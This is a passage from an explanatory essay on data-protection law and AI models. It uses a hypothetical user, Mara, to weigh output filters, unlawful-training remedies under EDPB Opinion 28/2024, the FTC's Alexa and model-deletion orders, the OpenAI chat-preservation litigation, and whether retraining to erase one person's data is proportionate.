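On this evidence, a provider can tell Mara that it has made her words harder to extract, but it can't honestly promise that they no longer influence the model. Of the options here, only retraining without her conversations removes that influence by design. Unlearning is still worth using while she waits for a retrained version.

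### Output filters

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites any content on a list. It takes effect within hours and does not change the model's weights.

However, the provider has to store a description of Jon's debts to hide them. A filter that looks for his full name will miss references to him as "Mara's brother", and one that blocks any mention of a Jon in debt will interfere with other people's conversations. A filter also does nothing if someone copies the model's weights and runs them without it.

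Filters work best for a specific passage that somebody has seen. The EDPB suggests letting people report what a model has repeated about them and how they got it to do so, so the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. Jon could make such a report if he came across the passage.

### When the training was unlawful

Mara's position would be stronger if she had never validly agreed, for example because the provider relied on a pop-up with the training switch already on. She could then ask for erasure on the ground that the provider had processed her data unlawfully.

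Under Opinion 28/2024, an authority can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. It may consider the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. A company that can fix the problem by retraining has a good argument against having to erase the model.

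Whether the company may keep using the model depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the company is not automatically banned from using it, but the authority should count the unlawful training against the company when weighing its interests against users'. Mara's provider would have to explain why people should expect it to run a model that it trained unlawfully.

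Another company that acquires the model must make its own checks. The EDPB expects it to consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and to check more closely when the risks are higher. A declaration under the EU's AI Act that a system complies with data-protection law isn't conclusive proof that it does.

If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect later use. The EDPB says authorities can still act against the training itself, but destroying an anonymous model would be hard to justify as protection for people whose data it no longer contains. The deterrent against training a model unlawfully, anonymising it and keeping the profit would therefore mostly be the fine, which would have to be large compared with what the model is worth. National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites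 an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data-protection rules.

### The Alexa case

American authorities have sometimes ordered companies to delete models, but their best-known case about voice recordings did not lead to such an order. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) accused Amazon of breaking children's privacy law and misleading users of its voice assistant, Alexa. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender.

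By default, Alexa saved an audio file and a transcript of every request forever. Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. The FTC replied that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping it indefinitely.

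Amazon also told parents that they could delete the recordings. Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and continued to use it to improve Alexa. The transcript disappeared from the user's screen, so users could not tell that Amazon still had it. Amazon similarly kept some location data that users had tried to delete, and problems with those deletions continued into early 2022. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, and roughly half of them did not need it for their work.

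Amazon settled for $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. That is about $31 per child's profile, or about 35 minutes of revenue at the annual rate given in the complaint. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court order also requires Amazon to delete children's profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them.

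The proposed text of the settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), forbids Amazon to use deleted recordings to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. In its announcement, the FTC quoted an official as saying that companies may not keep children's data for ever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". But the proposed order expressly doesn't limit the use of data products that Amazon made before the deletion, so Amazon could keep using models already trained on the recordings.

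The case therefore helps Mara more as a warning about storage than as a precedent on models. The FTC advised other businesses to also delete the copies in back-ups and separate databases. Mara's provider would repeat Amazon's mistake if it deleted her recordings but kept the transcripts.

The FTC has been tougher in other cases. In 2021, it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022, it made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. On the same day as the Alexa settlement, the FTC announced another requiring Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete models derived from videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully.

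Because these orders require the company to give up the model, nobody has to determine what training data it retains. They also remove the incentive to train on data without permission and settle any claims later. However, they can destroy a product because of a small part of its training data, so they suit a model built mainly on unlawful data better than one in which Mara's excerpts are a few among millions.

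### When a court forbids deletion

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting Mara's chats even if it wants to. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The publishers suspected that these chats might contain more evidence of whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company still holds some data from April to September 2025, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team can access this data, and only to meet legal obligations. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI must also keep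 preserving the outputs of certain accounts.

On 5 January 2026, a district judge upheld orders for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified chat logs. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Any one log therefore had perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a random sample. The court rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant chats and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

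OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, under controls meant to stop the plaintiffs from copying irrelevant material. Those controls matter because researchers have often identified people in texts without names.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI also faced complaints from users for keeping their chats. In early November, the judge had yet to rule on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

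The GDPR also lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims. But a duty to preserve data for such claims only requires storing it. If a court ordered Mara's provider to preserve her recordings, the provider would have to store them separately and could not use them for training.

### Whether erasing data from a model is too much to ask

Developers argue that removing one person's data from a model is disproportionate. Retraining takes money, energy and time, and other users gain nothing from it. Mara also gains little if her excerpts appeared once or twice among millions and the model almost certainly can't repeat them. CNIL accepts part of this argument. According to Hunton's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDPR*, the regulator treats the complexity and cost of answering a request as relevant and calls for "realistic and proportionate" solutions.

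The reply is that this makes refusal meaningless once training is done. The larger and more expensive the model, the weaker Mara's rights would be, and the company decides how quickly to train and whether to make removal possible. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* (2024) attributes companies' difficulty in complying with people's rights to the way language models work. On that view, the difficulty is a reason to build the models differently and shouldn't excuse a company from complying.

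CNIL's main compromise is a delay before training. Its *Informing data subjects* recommends this especially for sensitive data, because people's rights are so hard to exercise on the model. The delay does not help Mara a month after the release, or Jon, whom nobody informed.

The developers' argument is convincing against retraining immediately for one person, but much less so against ever doing it, because most providers train new versions anyway. Mara's provider could drop her excerpts at once, filter any passage she reports, build the next version from a copy of the model that predates her conversations, and retire the current model on a date it gives her. This would add little to the cost of the next release for a company that only fine-tunes. A developer that put chats into its base model couldn't offer her the same, which is a good reason to keep chats out of the base model.
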